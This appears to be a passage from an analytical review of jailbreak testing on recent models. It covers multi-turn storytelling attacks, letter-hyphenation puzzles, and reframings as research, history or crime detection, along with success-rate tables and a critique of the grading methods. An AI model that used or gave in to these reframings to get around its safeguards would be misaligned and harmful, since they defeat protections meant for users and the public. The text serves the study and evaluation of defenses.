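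About a month before the GPT-5 jailbreak, NeuralTrust had used Echo Chamber with Crescendo against Grok-4. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak* reports that the GPT-5 version replaced Crescendo with storytelling. The result looks very much like Deceptive Delight. The first message asks for text that connects a dangerous subject with harmless ones, the second asks for more about one of the stories, and the third asks for the dangerous details.

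Jordà argues that filters looking for keywords or bad intent are not enough, because no message asks openly for anything harmful. That is partly true of this attack, but its opening message named the weapon. A filter that combined the name with the later request for ingredients would have had ample evidence of harmful intent. The evidence is also thin, since NeuralTrust tested one objective on GPT-5 by hand and reports one success but no success rate. NeuralTrust recommends conversation-level monitoring and an AI gateway, which is the kind of product it sells.

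A third company, SPLX, which sells security testing for AI systems, also attacked GPT-5 in its launch week. According to SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*, one of SPLX's most effective methods put hyphens between the letters of a request and presented it as an encryption puzzle. The published example also used a persona and a long set of instructions. All of these techniques appeared in prompts that hobbyists shared in 2023 and 2024.

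SPLX rated GPT-4o as more robust than GPT-5, but the two had comparable StrongReject scores in OpenAI's own document. The tests used different attacks, and a company may train a model against a public benchmark without gaining as much protection against other attacks.

In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) analyzed these attacks to find which layer of protection fails. They sorted safety checks into four checkpoints, based on whether a check examines the prompt or the answer and whether it looks for suspicious words or harmful purpose. They then wrote 13 ways of rewording a request, each aimed at one checkpoint, and applied them to 81 harmful requests in 3,312 single-message tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

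A judge model graded each answer from 0 (full refusal) to 3 (full compliance). The weighted ASR is the average grade divided by three, so an answer that gives most of the information counts as two thirds of a success. The table gives the weighted ASR for several rewordings that each isolate an ingredient of a 2024 technique.

| Rewording | Where it appeared in 2024 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
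|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | – | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Disguised spelling | Pliny's prompts | 7% | 5% | 15% |
| Claim of academic research | Skeleton Key (as a safety-research claim) | 58% | 41% | 58% |
| Fiction | Deceptive Delight | 54% | 35% | 83% |
| Historical cases | Past-tense rewriting | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| How to detect the crime | – | 86% | 87% | 82% |

Disguised spelling alone no longer helps and may make a model more suspicious. In a similar test that split a request into pieces, Claude remarked on the attempt and refused. The other components still work to some degree by changing the apparent purpose of the request instead of hiding its words. SPLX succeeded with hyphens, but its prompt also used a persona and a puzzle.

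The weighted rate rose from 12–13% for direct requests and disguised wording to 72–79% for prompts aimed at output checks, and Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that output checks are the weakest layer. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because those prompts also stated a respectable purpose and so attacked two layers at once, as the researchers acknowledge. They could see only the models' answers, not which check had run, so they inferred the failing layer from the type of prompt. The results would be the same whether a developer's output filter failed or the developer had none.

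### The judge

The grading method can determine whether a model is counted as resisting an attack. Failure First graded its results twice, once with the kind of keyword check that many benchmarks use and once with language models that read the whole answer.

| Model | Keyword check | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 32% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | about 0% |
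| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 0% |

On the small models, the keyword check made 15 mistakes in 50 answers, all of which overstated the attack's success. It marked 48 of GPT-5.2's 64 answers as successful jailbreaks when none were. Strong models often refuse at length, discussing the subject and offering safer help, and a program that looks for refusal phrases classifies this as cooperation. The check can also miss a successful jailbreak. A larger Llama model began and ended one answer by declining but gave the forbidden information in between, and the check recorded a refusal.

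The corrected figures are also uncertain, because Failure First attributes them to Claude and Gemini in one place and to human validation in another, and it hasn't measured how often its judges agree. A judge would have to be very wrong to turn GPT-5.2's score into 75%, but the small models' scores could easily shift by an answer or two.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju show how much depends on the threshold. Their models refused fully in 28.7% of tests, let slip some details in about 7%, gave most of the information in 41.7% and complied fully in 22.6%. Counting only full compliance gives an ASR of 22.6%. Counting every answer with most of the information gives 64.3%, and counting any leak gives 71.3%. The weighted figure of 52.7% lies between these:

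0.07 × ⅓ + 0.417 × ⅔ + 0.226 ≈ 0.527

The 52.7% figure is an average of grades, not the share of attacks that worked. This measure can catch harmful details that a strict count misses, but it may also penalize a model for answering well. GPT-5's safe-completion training encourages it to give the safe part of an answer, and a judge that counts useful detail as a leak could penalize it for this.

The judge in this study, Claude Sonnet 4, was also given the general category of harm but not the request itself. Several rewordings had changed the question from how to commit a crime to how investigators detect it. An answer to the new question may help a criminal, but much of it may be ordinary advice for banks or the police. The judge agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 answers, but both may have drawn the line in the wrong place. Sonnet 4 was also one of the three models tested, which is partly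 why the researchers checked a sample by hand.

Across ten runs, 49% of configurations received the same grade every time, and another 43% received grades no more than one step apart. The researchers take this as evidence that one run is enough. It may not be enough for a strict count, since an answer with most of the information is only one step from full compliance.

### The subject of the request

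Tenable and NeuralTrust asked for the same incendiary weapon, a common choice for demonstrations. A success with it shows that a refusal failed, but not that an attacker would gain anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, mainly with cyberattacks in mind. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak that adds nothing to what people can already do with existing tools scores zero for capability gain, which limits its overall rating. The scale also rates scope, and the top score resembles universality because it requires a jailbreak to work in at least two unrelated categories without a redesign. A trick that works only for a widely known recipe would rank low on such a scale even if it succeeded every time.

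Success rates also varied widely by subject. In Conley and Chang's multi-turn tests, requests about murder succeeded in 46 of 75 attacks and requests about bomb threats in two of 54. Each model faced only about five attacks per subject, so these figures can describe the models as a group but not any one model. The researchers also deliberately chose hard prompts for sensitive subjects. In Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's tests, all three models were weaker on cyberattacks (54% to 67%, weighted) than on violence and weapons (27% to 49%), probably because security work needs the same knowledge that attackers use. However, they tried only four requests about violence and weapons.

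A single average hides such differences, including the uneven protection that Davies found at the UK AI Security Institute. It also changes if the tester includes more questions about profanity or fewer about weapons.

### Bare model or finished product

Most of the large tests measure models without some of their protections. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect Astra in use, and Cisco tests models without system messages, content filters or other customer safeguards. The scores help compare models' training, but they overstate what a user of the finished product could do.

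Adding a basic system message raised GPT-5's safety score in SPLX's tests from 13.6% to 57.1% and its security score from 2.4% to 43.4%, according to SC Media. SC Media doesn't explain how SPLX calculated these percentages, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. The scores suggest that a protective system message, which Microsoft had recommended against Skeleton Key, helps GPT-5 but that many attacks still succeed.

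OpenAI's 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol is another bare-model result that can mislead. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it strengthened the layers around the model, with classifiers that read the model's internal activity and wider coverage of universal jailbreaks found by automated testing. For Astra it put more of the effort into the model itself. The rise from 59% to 91.5% shows better training, but users of the two products may have noticed a smaller change.

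Settings also affect how easily a model can be jailbroken. In Cisco's test, turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%, a larger change than any difference between strategies. A customer who chooses the faster mode to save time may not realise that it is also easier to jailbreak. In Failure First's test, Anthropic's input filter stopped some of the old prompts before Claude could read them. Those results don't show how Claude would have answered, but they fairly reflect what an attacker using Claude Code would encounter.

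### Technique by technique

The table sets the later tests against the 2024 techniques. A dash marks a case that none of them covered.

| 2024 technique | What testers ran | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Eight prepared scenarios | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 8 | Failure First |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | New examples, hundreds of shots | – | – | – |
| Crescendo | Ten scenarios cut to one message each | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 10, not a real test of the technique | Failure First |
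| Crescendo | New four-question conversation | GPT-5 | One success, number of attempts unknown | Tenable |
| Crescendo | New multi-turn attacks | 15 closed models | 20.0% per attack | Conley and Chang |
| Shared personas | 17 prepared scenarios | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 17 | Failure First |
| Shared personas | New role play over several turns | 15 closed models | 29.9% per attack | Conley and Chang |
| Godmode GPT | Original instructions | – | – | – |
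| Skeleton Key | Seven prepared scenarios | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 7 | Failure First |
| Skeleton Key | Full multi-turn version | – | – | – |
| Past-tense rewriting | Single message about historical cases | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67–69% weighted | Dhahbi and Thimmaraju |
| Deceptive Delight | Related story-based attack | GPT-5 | One success, no rate | Jordà |
| Bad Likert Judge | Any version | – | – | – |

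Past-tense rewriting is the best documented in later tests, because Said and Sani also measured it on three flagship models of late 2025. Unit 42's two techniques are the worst documented, because its DeepSeek test produced no success rate and it did not name the models in its original tests, which rules out a comparison. Fire and colleagues tried a months-old Reddit prompt, which would have been a useful retest of an unchanged prompt if they had published a success rate.

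Many-shot jailbreaking is the most surprising gap in the testing, because Anthropic's formula gives a testable prediction. Eight prepared scenarios can't show whether a current model's curve flattens or keeps falling over several hundred examples.
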